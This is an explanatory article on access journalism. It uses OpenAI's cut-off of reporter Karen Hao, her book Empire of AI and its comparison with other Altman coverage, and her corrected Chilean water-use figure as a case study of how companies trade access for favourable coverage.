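# Access and criticism in reporting on AI companies: Karen Hao and OpenAI

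## What is access journalism, and how can a company use access to influence coverage?

Access journalism is reporting that depends on the continued cooperation of the people or organisation it covers. Access includes anything an organisation can grant or refuse an outsider, such as interviews, office visits, advance briefings, documents and permission for staff to talk. A reporter who will need more access later has a reason to soften their coverage now, and most people who use the term mean it as a criticism. The problem is an old one in political and business news, and it matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because much of what an outsider would want to know about them happens in private. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave the reporter Karen Hao access in 2019 and, by her account, refused to speak to her for three years after it saw her critical profile published.

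Adversarial reporters, by contrast, test the subject's account and pursue the story with or without the subject's approval, though they need not be hostile.

Much of the argument about access journalism and adversarial journalism goes back to Dean Starkman, a Wall Street Journal veteran who asked in his 2014 book *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* why the American business press missed the approach of the 2008 financial crisis. Starkman calls the adversarial tradition accountability journalism. According to Australian Book Review's summary of his distinction, access journalism depends on information from the powerful, while accountability journalism depends on information about them. In ProMarket's summary, reporters before the crash had mostly asked industry insiders, who told them that everything was fine. Michael Hudson and Gillian Tett published some critical work, but according to Talking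 Biz News it was lost among profiles of chief executives and chatter from analysts.

Resilience's *Reviewing The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* quotes a passage in which Starkman says the two schools hold radically different ideas of what journalism is. Working reporters do not fit neatly into one school or the other. Mark Gurman, who has covered Apple for nearly seventeen years, told Columbia Journalism Review for *One Company, One Beat* that a good reporter should be able to get access from a company and also get stories when it gives none. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for the New York Times, has learned to "never ask and only tell". He tells the company that a story is coming and will run regardless, and offers to hear its side. This approach is adversarial by the definition above, but it still allows for an interview. The Boston Globe team that exposed sexual abuse in the Catholic Church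 in 2002 had no access to its main subject. The cardinal of Boston had no interest in even seeing faxed questions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Access Isn't Everything* (2026).

### What access is worth

Each form of access has a value on both sides, or nobody would trade in it.

| Form of access | What the reporter gains | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with an executive | Quotations, a reply to criticism, sometimes an exclusive | Its own account, in its own words, high up in the story |
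| Office visit or embed (a stay inside an organisation, for a set time and on terms the organisation sets) | Scenes, overheard talk, a sense of who defers to whom | Control over the rooms, dates and people |
| Advance briefing or early use of a product | Time to write before rivals can | Coverage on launch day, with the launch as its subject |
| Documents and data | Evidence that others can check | A choice of which records outsiders see |
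| Permission for staff to talk | Technical explanation from sources who are not risking their jobs | Knowledge of who said what |

Exclusives matter a lot to a reporter's career. For *Meet the press* (2022), Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18. According to Talking Biz News, almost 80 per cent called exclusive content very important to their job performance, and more than 60 per cent said they were very likely to hold private phone calls with company management.

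Reporters also have better reasons than their careers to want access, because they have to see some things for themselves. Taffy Brodesser-Akner, who writes profiles for the New York Times, told Columbia Journalism Review that she spent three days on the actor Billy Bob Thornton's tour bus, while most other subjects gave her two hours, which always turned out to be ninety minutes. A prepared account is harder to keep up for three days than for ninety minutes. Access also helps with technical subjects, because the engineer who built a system can often explain in a short conversation why a result is weaker than the announcement suggests.

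Even the most adversarial reporter should accept that access to a company's reply is useful, because a story that nobody at the company has seen before publication is more likely to contain mistakes. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told Columbia Journalism Review that officials often assume no good can come of answering. But when reporters present a subject with rigorously established facts, the subject will often respond, add context, and correct errors.

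In Columbia Journalism Review's introduction to its 2026 issue on access, the author Michael Wolff denies that a journalist can get too close to the people they cover. Jemele Hill recalls in the same introduction that, after six years of covering one university's teams, she asked her editor for a different beat because she was "getting too chummy" with the people she wrote about.

### Selection, reward and anticipation

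A company can turn access into influence in three ways, and the least visible are probably the most effective.

A company can influence coverage before any reporting begins by choosing which reporters get access. It receives more requests than it wants to grant, so its press office looks at each applicant's previous work and admits those whose work it liked. Those reporters get scenes and quotations, while everyone else writes from outside, later and with less detail. Coverage as a whole then leans towards the company, even though no reporter has changed a word. Something similar has happened in American politics. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Access Issue* describes how influencers whom officials consider friendly have displaced traditional reporters from the Pentagon and the White House press pool.

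A company can reward or punish reporters after publication. It can give the next exclusive to a reporter whose last story it liked, and answer another more slowly or not at all. The most severe punishment is a cut-off, in which the company refuses to deal with a particular reporter or outlet after unwelcome coverage. Some companies also attack reporters publicly. Edward Niedermeyer, who has reported on Tesla since 2008, told Columbia Journalism Review that the company published a blog post attacking him over his reporting on its battery-swap programme.

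Reporters can also soften a piece in anticipation, without the company doing anything. They have seen what happened to a colleague, or can guess what would happen to them, and they adjust the piece before anyone makes a threat. This leaves no written record of pressure from the company.

A simple rule shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration only, and the numbers are invented. Let B be the value of a story to the reporter, p the chance that publishing it brings a cut-off, L the value of the access the reporter would then lose, and r the share of that loss that other sources can replace. The reporter publishes if

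B > p × L × (1 − r)

Suppose a critical story is worth B = 4 to a reporter, the chance of losing access by publishing it is p = 0.5, and the loss would be L = 10. With no other sources (r = 0), the expected loss is 5, so the reporter holds back. If former employees and documents can replace 60 per cent of what the company supplied (r = 0.6), the expected loss falls to 2 and the story runs. Publishing becomes worthwhile once r exceeds 0.2, so even a modest set of outside sources would be enough.

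Now suppose the reporter has no outside sources but puts the risk of a cut-off, p, at only 0.3. The expected loss is 3, so the reporter publishes the story. If the company then cuts off someone at another paper, the first reporter may raise the estimate of p to 0.5 and drop the story, in which case the cut-off has affected both people.

Reporters can also publish a milder version, which the rule leaves out. If the milder version is worth 3 instead of 4 but lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1, then at r = 0 it has a net value of 2, compared with −1 for the full story and 0 for publishing nothing. At r = 0.6 the full story is worth publishing, with a net value of 2, but the milder version is still better, at 2.6. The full story is better only when r is above 0.75. If real newsrooms are anything like this, access will lead reporters to cut paragraphs more often than whole stories, and missing paragraphs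 are very hard to count.

Reporters have the most control over r. The media critic Erik Wemple told Editor & Publisher that other people will help once they see the interest, so reporters are wrong to believe a story depends on one person's help. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor, calls a story reported this way a "write-around" and concedes that working from the outside in takes longer. Few reporters get as much time as Dana Priest, who spent nearly two years on the Washington Post's 2010 series about secret counterterrorism units, relying on frustrated insiders who showed her things inside the buildings.

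### Evidence from executives, analysts and reporters

The closest test of these effects is a study of ordinary listed companies. *Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011) used a large survey of relations between chief executives and journalists. It found that chief executives tended to ingratiate themselves with journalists after their firms disclosed low earnings, and that the journalists responded with relatively positive reports. After negative reports, chief executives limited or cut off communication with the writer, which deterred other journalists from writing negatively about the firm. In a passage that Talking Biz News quotes, Westphal and Deephouse add that journalists whom an executive had befriended were more reluctant to include "highly negative performance information". *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press* (Westphal, Park and colleagues, 2012) found that praise from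 other chief executives also improved what journalists wrote about a firm's leadership.

Stock analysts, like reporters, publish judgements on companies and depend on executives for much of what they know. *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (Westphal and Clement, 2008) examined the favours executives do for analysts after bad news. A press report quoted in Felix Salmon's *To Get Good Research, Phone the Analyst, Don't Read his Reports* (2007) gave the paper's main figures a year before it was published. Nearly two thirds of the analysts admitted receiving favours, most commonly an introduction to an executive at a rival firm. Executives did more favours the further earnings fell short of market expectations. Analysts who had received two favours were 50 per cent less likely than their colleagues to downgrade the company after poor results.

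IR Impact's *Companies deter sell-side objectivity* (2005) reported a survey of 732 analysts who work for banks and brokers. Nearly 40 per cent said they had felt cut off by a company after downgrading its stock. One said that after a "sell" rating, a company refused to speak to them or allow them on its quarterly calls.

A University of Washington study (2006) found statistical evidence that companies discriminated against critical analysts before October 2000, but none afterwards. That month, an American rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect, which stops companies from giving important information to favoured analysts and investors before everyone else. The study may be compatible with the earlier finding, since an analyst can feel shut out without losing anything that matters to the work. If so, the rule worked by reducing L. Companies could still refuse to talk to critical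 analysts, but those private conversations were worth less. The rule does not cover what companies tell reporters.

Call and colleagues found that financial journalists regard holding companies to account as one of their main purposes, and that they often face negative consequences for unfavourable articles. In a 2018 draft of the paper, they also described the incentive to put a positive spin on company news to keep inside sources as "substantial". This evidence relies heavily on survey answers, which could be biased in either direction. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, but journalists have little reason to admit that they softened their coverage.

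### Disney and the Los Angeles Times

Cutting off a news outlet's access can also fail. On 24 September 2017 the Los Angeles Times published a story on Disney's business ties with Anaheim, California, where Disneyland is. The story suggested that the company was not paying its fair share. Disney complained of "unfair coverage", as PBS (2017) reported, and stopped inviting the paper to advance screenings of its films. The paper's film critics therefore lost access because of an investigation into city politics.

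Alyssa Rosenberg of the Washington Post announced that she would skip Disney's screenings until the Los Angeles Times could attend, and the New York Times and the A.V. Club joined her. On 7 November, four critics' associations said they had voted to disqualify Disney's films from their year-end awards. Disney restored access the same day, in a statement that attributed the decision to "productive discussions" with the Los Angeles Times's new leadership (Huddleston, 2017).

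The boycott worked because Disney stood to lose reviews from many newspapers, plus the awards, instead of reviews from just one. In On the Media's *Who Won the Disney Boycott?* (2017), host Bob Garfield dissented, worrying about rival outlets becoming too close and withholding coverage to make a point. The example may also not apply to less visible exclusions. Disney had publicly excluded a whole newspaper from a routine event. If a company merely stops answering one reporter's emails, other journalists have little to protest about together, and a competitor may be glad to get the interview.

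### What AI companies bring to the bargain

Studies of AI news show that it relies heavily on industry, which suggests, but does not prove, that access shapes the coverage. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018) examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets. It found that nearly 60 per cent of articles concerned new products, announcements and initiatives, and that industry sources outnumbered academic ones almost two to one. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned. But the newspaper had sued OpenAI over copyright the month before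 the sample began, so a wish to please OpenAI is unlikely to explain its reliance on industry sources.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared AI news across regions and found North American coverage disproportionately cautionary, largely in keeping with the negativity of North American news in general. Cautionary stories can still reflect the industry's view of the subject, because AI executives often warn about their own technology.

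AI companies can also reach the public without going through reporters, which weakens reporters' bargaining position. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays host for three hours every weekday. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". In the same message, which OpenAI (2026) published, she promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. She also said that the show would sit within OpenAI's strategy organisation, under the executive Chris Lehane, and that the hosts would help with communications and marketing. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, the show will wind down its advertising business, which presumably leaves it dependent on its owner.

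Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not expect the show's hosts to go any easier on the company. Whether or not they do, other reporters are more likely to be refused interviews, because a company with its own daily show loses less by refusing them. A company can also use a reporter's request for comment as material for its own channels. An editor at the New York Times told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that some subjects ignore the paper's questions and then publish a rebuttal before the story appears.

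AI companies now also pay publishers. The Irish Times (2026) counted 18 licensing agreements between OpenAI and news organisations, including the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Financial Times. Typically, the publisher lets ChatGPT use its articles in answers and receives attribution, links and OpenAI's technology. The largest reported deal, with News Corp, is worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the trade site Everything-PR. Columbia Journalism Review reported that OpenAI is also paying to start thirteen local newsletters at Axios under a three-year agreement.

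In an interview with The Decoder, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis called such deals pure lobbying. That may be too strong, since News Corp, according to Everything-PR, licenses its work to one AI company while suing another. If the money does affect coverage, it probably does so through editors and owners, because reporters do not negotiate licences. An older Pew Research Center survey suggests this. Among journalists who believed that newsrooms ignored stories to protect corporate interests, three quarters said reporters got signals from superiors or anticipated their displeasure, while only 8 per cent said reporters avoided such stories entirely on their own. Yet 58 per cent of journalists in the survey said that colleagues at least sometimes suspect a conflict of interest when a story simply lacked merit.

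Groups other than AI companies also pay for coverage of AI. In November 2025 NBC News revealed that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that had criticised it. The reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays journalists to cover AI inside established newsrooms. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) found that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about this funding, not about the story's content.

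## What happened between Karen Hao and OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to share its research. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear people would misuse it. In March it set up a "capped-profit" company that could pay early investors up to 100 times what they put in, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

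### Three days in August 2019

Hao was early in her career and covered AI for MIT Technology Review. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that she was given the profile of OpenAI because the company seemed just serious enough to profile but not serious enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter. *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about the company, describes how she emailed Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, to propose the piece. Clark referred her to the head of communications, who offered three days of interviews and time in the office. OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal after she had made these arrangements, so she arrived with more to ask about.

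Hao's embed at OpenAI began on 7 August 2019. She first met with Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hao asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on that rather than on something else.

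Hao has given two different accounts of Brockman's answer. In the book, he nods and replies that AGI could help with problems too complex for people, such as climate change and medicine. When she told the story on stage in 2026, she said he paused for around 12 seconds, which she took to mean that the company's leaders could not explain what they were doing. He may have paused and then given the answer in the book, but he seems practised in the written account and stumped in the talk by what Hao called a softball question. The written version probably deserves more weight than a remark in front of an audience.

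Hao had expected openness because OpenAI advertised it, but it kept her off some floors and out of some meetings, and controlled whom she could talk to. She acknowledged to Cadwalladr that such controls are much more normal for a company. It bothered her to find them at a nonprofit that was supposed to be fully transparent. OpenAI could fairly have replied that most laboratories keep visiting reporters away from unpublished work, and that three days with its staff was generous. But the restrictions seem to have backfired, since Hao says they made her start asking more questions.

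After the visit, Clark warned employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service, not to speak to Hao outside approved conversations. OpenAI's security guard also received her photograph and instructions to watch for her in case she came back without permission. These measures do not appear to have been revenge for the profile, because Hao places both in the period when she was still reporting, months before it came out. They would also have made much less sense after publication, when the employees who wanted to talk had already done so.

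They look more like precautions against a story that the company could no longer control. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a short account of the controversy, says that OpenAI forbade employees to talk to the press, so Clark may partly have been restating a general rule. If OpenAI retaliated against Hao, it must have done so after publication.

### The profile

MIT Technology Review published the profile on 17 February 2020. For it, Hao conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts, and obtained internal documents. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorised to speak or feared retaliation. So although OpenAI initially gave Hao access, much of her evidence came from people the company had not put forward.

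Hao's central claim was that OpenAI operated differently in private from what it espoused in public. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted her word for this, "misalignment". She argued that competition and the need for ever more funding had eroded the company's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

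Some of the evidence was already public, including the capped-profit structure and the Microsoft deal. *OpenAI Under Fire* reports that critics saw the cap of 100 times as a ploy to inflate expectations of returns. They also accused the company of overstating its results and of dramatising GPT-2 by withholding the code.

In its early years, OpenAI gave outsiders full access to tools such as Gym, a set of environments for training AI systems by trial and error. By 2019 it was keeping some projects quiet and requiring employees to sign non-disclosure agreements. Hao described employees who worked long hours, talked about their jobs through meals, and treated AI research as an identity. She also said the charter, which set out OpenAI's principles, had taken on a quasi-religious quality.

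Hao also acknowledged in the profile that people admired OpenAI for its mission, and she let Dario Amodei, then its research director, explain the company's approach to safety. She told Cadwalladr that she thought she had been "honestly quite nice to them".

Some readers disagreed strongly with the article. Rao Kambhampati, a past president of the main American AI society who had himself criticised OpenAI, thought it read like a hit piece without any revelation to justify that tone. Others pointed out that DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars had also been accused of hype. This is a reasonable objection to the tone, and it shows that OpenAI was not unusual in exaggerating. But it doesn't answer the claim about secrecy, because few of those other companies had chosen a name that promised openness.

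One reader from outside OpenAI went further and recommended publicly warning people about Hao, so that journalists would learn that uncharitable articles make people less willing to invite them in. Cutting off a reporter's access deters such articles in the same way.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, replied on Twitter. He called for more transparency from OpenAI and for regulation of advanced AI, and wrote that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high". Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* noted that the profile was somewhat more positive. Musk's support is weak evidence that Hao was right, because he conceded in the same replies that he had very limited insight into the company, and because he had a grievance. Hao said in The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Whistleblower*, a March 2026 podcast interview, that Musk left when Brockman and Sutskever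 switched their support to Altman as head of the planned for-profit company.

### Altman's email to staff

Hao later obtained Altman's email to employees about the profile, and she quotes from it in the book. Altman wrote that the article was "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He thought its criticism that people's perception of OpenAI did not match the reality was fair. He also thought it was good that OpenAI had adapted, and he did not propose to change how the company worked. He thought that after a few weeks, it should start reminding people of its commitment to its original principles.

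Altman considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and he told employees that an investigation had begun. He disapproved of Musk's tweets but did not want a public fight for the press to cover.

Altman's message to his staff is the best single piece of evidence in the affair. He had no reason to flatter Hao when writing to his own employees, yet he granted the main point of her profile, which makes it hard to dismiss the piece as a baseless ambush. The message also shows that leaks worried him most. A reporter with leaked documents can manage without interviews, and looking for the leaker is a way to cut off that access too.

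Hao's paraphrases of the email are looser than the text in the book. In the podcast she said Altman told the company that the profile was "not great". Two months later she told Cadwalladr that Altman had written that it was bad and would affect fundraising, but that everyone should do good work and prove the reporter wrong, because a public fight would draw more attention to the profile. The advice to avoid a fight matches the published extracts, but the remark about fundraising is not in them. Hao may have been remembering a passage that she didn't print, or she may have combined the email with something else she had learnt. A company that needed billions of dollars could plausibly have worried about its investors, but her recollection in 2026 is the only evidence that Altman wrote that the profile would affect fundraising.

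Facebook had a similar experience with Hao a year later. It gave her access to its Responsible AI team, and in March 2021 she reported that the company's drive for growth had impeded its work against misinformation. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, immediately criticised the story on Twitter, whereas OpenAI had mostly kept quiet and stopped talking to her.

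### The cut-off

In the book, Hao writes that OpenAI would not speak to her again for three years. She said in the podcast the company had told her explicitly that it would not take part in anything she did or respond to any of her questions.

She also told a story about a colleague who covered AI at MIT Technology Review. OpenAI sent him a press release and said it would love him to write about it. He was busy and suggested sending it to Hao instead. The company declined, saying it had "a history" with her.

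If the story is accurate, OpenAI had cut off Hao but not her magazine. The colleague could confirm or deny it. The magazine's later articles also suggest this. In January 2021, while Hao still worked there, it quoted Sutskever in a report on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. In March 2023, a year after she left, it published a long account of how ChatGPT came about, based on interviews with the people who built it.

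OpenAI lost little by cutting off only Hao, because it could still reach the magazine's readers. Her colleagues had no public event to boycott, unlike the film critics when Disney shut out the Los Angeles Times. The editors could keep covering OpenAI by assigning someone else, which over time would have taken Hao off the subject without anyone deciding to remove her.

Little evidence from OpenAI itself shows that it had a deliberate policy of not dealing with Hao. The published extracts from Altman's email contain no such instruction, and the Slack warning came too early to be evidence of one. The policy's existence, wording and length all rest on Hao's memory. Her account is plausible and fits the company's later conduct towards her book, but no document supports it in the way that Altman's email documents his reaction.

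Her descriptions of the cut-off do not quite agree with each other either. She told Cadwalladr in May 2026 that after the profile she was "blacklisted from ever interviewing people at the organisation again". Taken literally, this is wrong, because by her own count she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives for the book. It could be true if she meant interviews that the company had approved, since she hasn't described one taking place after 2019. But even then, "ever" omits that OpenAI started talking to her again after three years and later offered her interviews, as she had told the podcast two months earlier. The podcast account is more specific and more reliable.

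Contact resumed after Hao joined the Wall Street Journal in March 2022. She thinks OpenAI felt "a bit compelled" to talk to her because of the newspaper's standing. Her inference is reasonable, because contact resumed about three years after the profile, around early 2023. ChatGPT had just made OpenAI famous, and the company would have found it awkward to ignore a reporter at one of the main American business newspapers. Hao requested comment and interviews for every piece, and she says the relationship became more productive. The Journal had hired her to cover Chinese technology from Hong Kong, so for some of those three years she needed OpenAI less than an AI reporter in San Francisco would have.

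The cut-off affected how Hao thought about her work, at least for a while. She told the podcast that she had wondered whether she should have been nicer in the profile to keep her access, and called this a "horrible question to ask as a journalist". She was alarmed enough to ask herself whether she had misunderstood the job. Her mentors told her that if a company closed one door, another would always be open and she had to find it. A junior reporter with less encouragement might well have written a softer piece next time.

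Hao now says she feels lucky that OpenAI shut her out early, because she had to learn to report without its help. Cadwalladr suggested that it was probably the best thing that could have happened to Hao. Perhaps it was, but it worked out for Hao, and reporters who lost their access and moved to another beat do not get interviewed about it years later.

### The failed talks over the book

In 2023 Hao left the Journal to write *Empire of AI* full time. She says that she told OpenAI about the book at once because she wanted to reflect the company's perspective, and that OpenAI agreed to arrange interviews and let her come back to the office. This was a reversal, given how the company had reacted to her last visit.

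Hao and OpenAI were still working out the details in November 2023, when the company's board fired Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. According to Hao, the company then kept postponing. She had already booked flights to San Francisco and asked several times when they would reschedule, but eventually she received an email saying that OpenAI would not take part and that there would be no interviews or visit.

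Hao says OpenAI turned her away because the board crisis had made it very sensitive to scrutiny. The timing supports her, and a company whose directors have just removed and reinstated its chief executive has obvious reasons to keep an author out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI cooperated with two other books, Keach Hagey's about Altman and Ashlee Vance's about OpenAI. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called Hagey's book "the authorised version" and said OpenAI had kept Hao at arm's length. The crisis may explain why OpenAI became more careful about which authors it cooperated with. Hao's 2020 profile of the company is the most likely reason it chose against her, though nobody at OpenAI has been quoted as saying so.

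The offer came to nothing and may have delayed her reporting. An author who expects official interviews has a reason to put off contacting employees privately while talks continue, because the company might find out and withdraw. The podcast's host said that the team of one prominent person in AI had similarly held out the prospect of an interview to him for about 18 months. He thought, and Hao agreed, that the best outcome for such people was to keep the offer open forever, since the interviewer would stay pleasant and avoid their critics in the meantime.

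None of this proves that OpenAI was stalling on purpose. It may have been sincere when it first agreed, and the months after the crisis were chaotic enough to delay any visit. The delay would have affected an author's timetable in much the same way whether or not it was deliberate.

Hao carried on without the interviews, but she told OpenAI what she was finding, sent it 40 pages of requests for comment, and gave it more than a month to reply. This is how adversarial reporting is supposed to work. OpenAI could no longer control what she asked or whom else she spoke to, but it could still correct her before the book went to print.

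During these exchanges, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books, those by Hagey and Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that Hagey and Vance were trying to. Hao is certain that he meant her, because she knew of only three books on the way.

Altman did not name Hao or point to anything she had got wrong, and *Empire of AI* was not yet on sale, so readers could not judge the charge. He did publicly confirm that OpenAI had helped two authors and not the third, which people had until then heard mainly from Hao. The exact date of the post is unclear. Hao told Big Think that it came "right before publication", and the book came out on 20 May 2025, but in the podcast she placed it during the weeks when OpenAI was considering her questions, which suggests somewhat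 earlier in the spring. She reposted it with a note that the unnamed book was hers, and told Big Think that Altman had drawn attention to the book.

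## What did reporting without OpenAI's cooperation find, and how accurate was it?

*Empire of AI* came out on the same day as *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had the access that Hao had lost. According to Porchlight Books, she spent hours with Altman and interviewed his family, friends, teachers, investors and colleagues.

Both reporters interviewed many people, though the published counts vary. Porchlight Books gives more than 250 interviews for Hagey, while her British publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *The Optimist*, gives more than 200. Big Think says Hao interviewed more than 260 people. PPC Land gives over 150 interviews with current and former OpenAI employees, while Hao and The Nation (2025) put the number of those employees at more than 90. Hao's three figures could all be right if some of the 90 employees gave her more than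 one interview and the other 170 or so people worked elsewhere. Her research was therefore about as broad as Hagey's, and OpenAI's refusal to cooperate did not keep her from interviewing its staff.

### Altman's firing in November 2023

When OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid". Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats when he returned. Both authors tried to find out what had happened.

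The two books largely agree about Altman's removal. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both, says Hagey traced the move to two of Altman's most senior colleagues, Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and not to the independent directors, who were commonly assumed to have led it. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* summarises her account, in which a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the OpenAI Startup Fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors. Months later the board found out that Altman owned the fund. Sutskever then called Helen Toner, a director and AI safety researcher, and suggested that she talk to Murati. In Hagey's telling, Murati told Toner that Altman would say whatever he needed to get his way, and would undermine people if that failed.

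Transformer found that Hao corroborated nearly everything in Hagey's book and often expanded on it. SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI* confirms that Hao also reported Altman's undisclosed ownership of the fund. Hao added that several senior executives had described Altman's behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that he seemingly lied to the directors even while they were confronting him about lying. Hagey wrote more about his life before OpenAI, including his time at the start-up investor Y Combinator, where he used the firm's equity to help lure people to OpenAI.

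The people who knew most about the firing had turned against Altman, and OpenAI's press office was never going to put reporters in touch with them. Hagey's access gave her material on Altman's childhood and family, along with his own explanations, but she had to report the most damaging part of her book in much the same way as Hao did.

The two authors drew different conclusions from similar facts. The Economist thought Hagey explained away some of Altman's behaviour as a dislike of conflict and ordinary Silicon Valley haste, while Hao accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. The Economist's reviewer wrote that being kept at a distance gave Hao's account "more bite", but that she went too far in likening AI companies to colonial empires. After reading both books, the reviewer still found Hao's concerns about Altman valid.

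Transformer called Hao's reporting exemplary and her book more damning than Hagey's, but judged Hagey's the better book because polemics and a lack of focus undermined Hao's. Some of this criticism is about AI more than journalism. The reviewer objects that Hao dismisses the idea of AGI and treats catastrophic risks as a distraction, and a reader who shares her views might prefer her book.

### The non-disparagement agreements

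Access may have made more difference to how the authors handled a scandal in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity, and it released former employees from the agreements. Piper then published company documents that contained such equity provisions and carried Altman's signature.

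Transformer complains that Hagey is sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially on this affair, whereas Hao presents it as another example of him lying. Hagey and Hao could read the same documents, so they differed in how far they believed his explanation. An author who has spent hours with someone has heard his side at its most persuasive, and may reasonably want to be fair to him. Hao's reading is more likely, but Hagey had some reason for caution, because Altman's signature on the documents doesn't quite prove that he knew what was in them.

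The agreements also gave former employees a financial reason to refuse interviews with reporters. OpenAI dropped the agreements a year before the two books came out, which probably helped both authors.

### Why the comparison proves little

Hagey wrote a biography and Hao a critique of an industry, so they would have written different books even with identical access. They also seem to have relied on some of the same people for the story of the firing, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Most importantly, OpenAI chose whom to help. If *The Optimist* is gentler, that may be because Hagey was always likely to write a gentler book, and OpenAI may have cooperated with her for that reason.

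A later investigation shows that a story can be harsh even when its subject cooperates. In April 2026 the New Yorker published a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spent 18 months on it. According to The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, they interviewed well over 100 people and talked to Altman about a dozen times. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that they also drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and Amodei, which Farrow and Marantz described as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

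Farrow said both Hagey and Hao had done great work, but that the public still lacked a definitive account of the evidence behind the firing. He and Marantz found that the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the matter after Altman's return, had briefed people orally and produced no written report. OpenAI published only an 800-word press release. They also reported that a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company was recorded as abstaining, which OpenAI disputes.

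Farrow told The Verge that he left out some material after Altman convinced him in interviews that it was sensational, even if true. The profile also includes Altman's explanation that his reputation came from wanting to please people and avoid conflict, which he said had caused problems earlier in his career.

The interviews also gave the reporters statements to check. Altman told them he believed that everyone who joined the board later had received WilmerHale's oral briefing, and a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. Hao could not do this kind of checking because Altman was not answering her questions.

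### A water figure wrong by a factor of 1,000

The best-known mistake in *Empire of AI* concerns a data centre that Google, not OpenAI, wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. In a chapter on the environment, Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than one thousand times as much water as the whole population.

The error came to light six months after publication, when Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington (the movement tries to work out how to do the most good), questioned the figure on his blog. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), he divided the town's supposed consumption by its population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, less than people need to drink to stay alive.

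Hao (2025) has published the full calculation. Google's environmental report said the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. A document from the local water agency put the residents' consumption in 2019 at 5,097,946.72, which she took to be litres. Dividing the first annual figure by the second gives about 1,045. But the agency's figure was in cubic metres, of 1,000 litres each, so the residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres and the ratio is 1.045. The corrected sentence says that the data centre could use more water than the entire population.

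Hao blamed the document, which she said gave its figures in litres. A month earlier, Masley had pointed out to her that the agency's numbers had no units. In the translation she posted in their exchange under his article, the word "liters" appears only where the agency repeats her side's request. The answer gives only "amounts", so the agency may never have claimed its figures were in litres.

Masley also objected to the 169-litre figure because it was the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a permit for the same daily maximum and used about 20 per cent of it. For Cerrillos, Masley assumed slightly more than that, one million US gallons a day, and concluded that the data centre would have used about 22 per cent as much water as the town. His own arithmetic contains an error, since a million gallons a day is about 1.4 billion litres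 a year and he wrote 1.77 billion.

| Assumption | Data centre, litres a year | Ratio to residents' use |
|---|---|---|
| As first printed, with the wrong units for the town | 5.33 billion | 1,045 |
| Correct units, maximum permitted use | 5.33 billion | 1.05 |
| Correct units, one million gallons a day | 1.39 billion | 0.27 |
| Correct units, 20 per cent of the permit | 1.07 billion | 0.21 |

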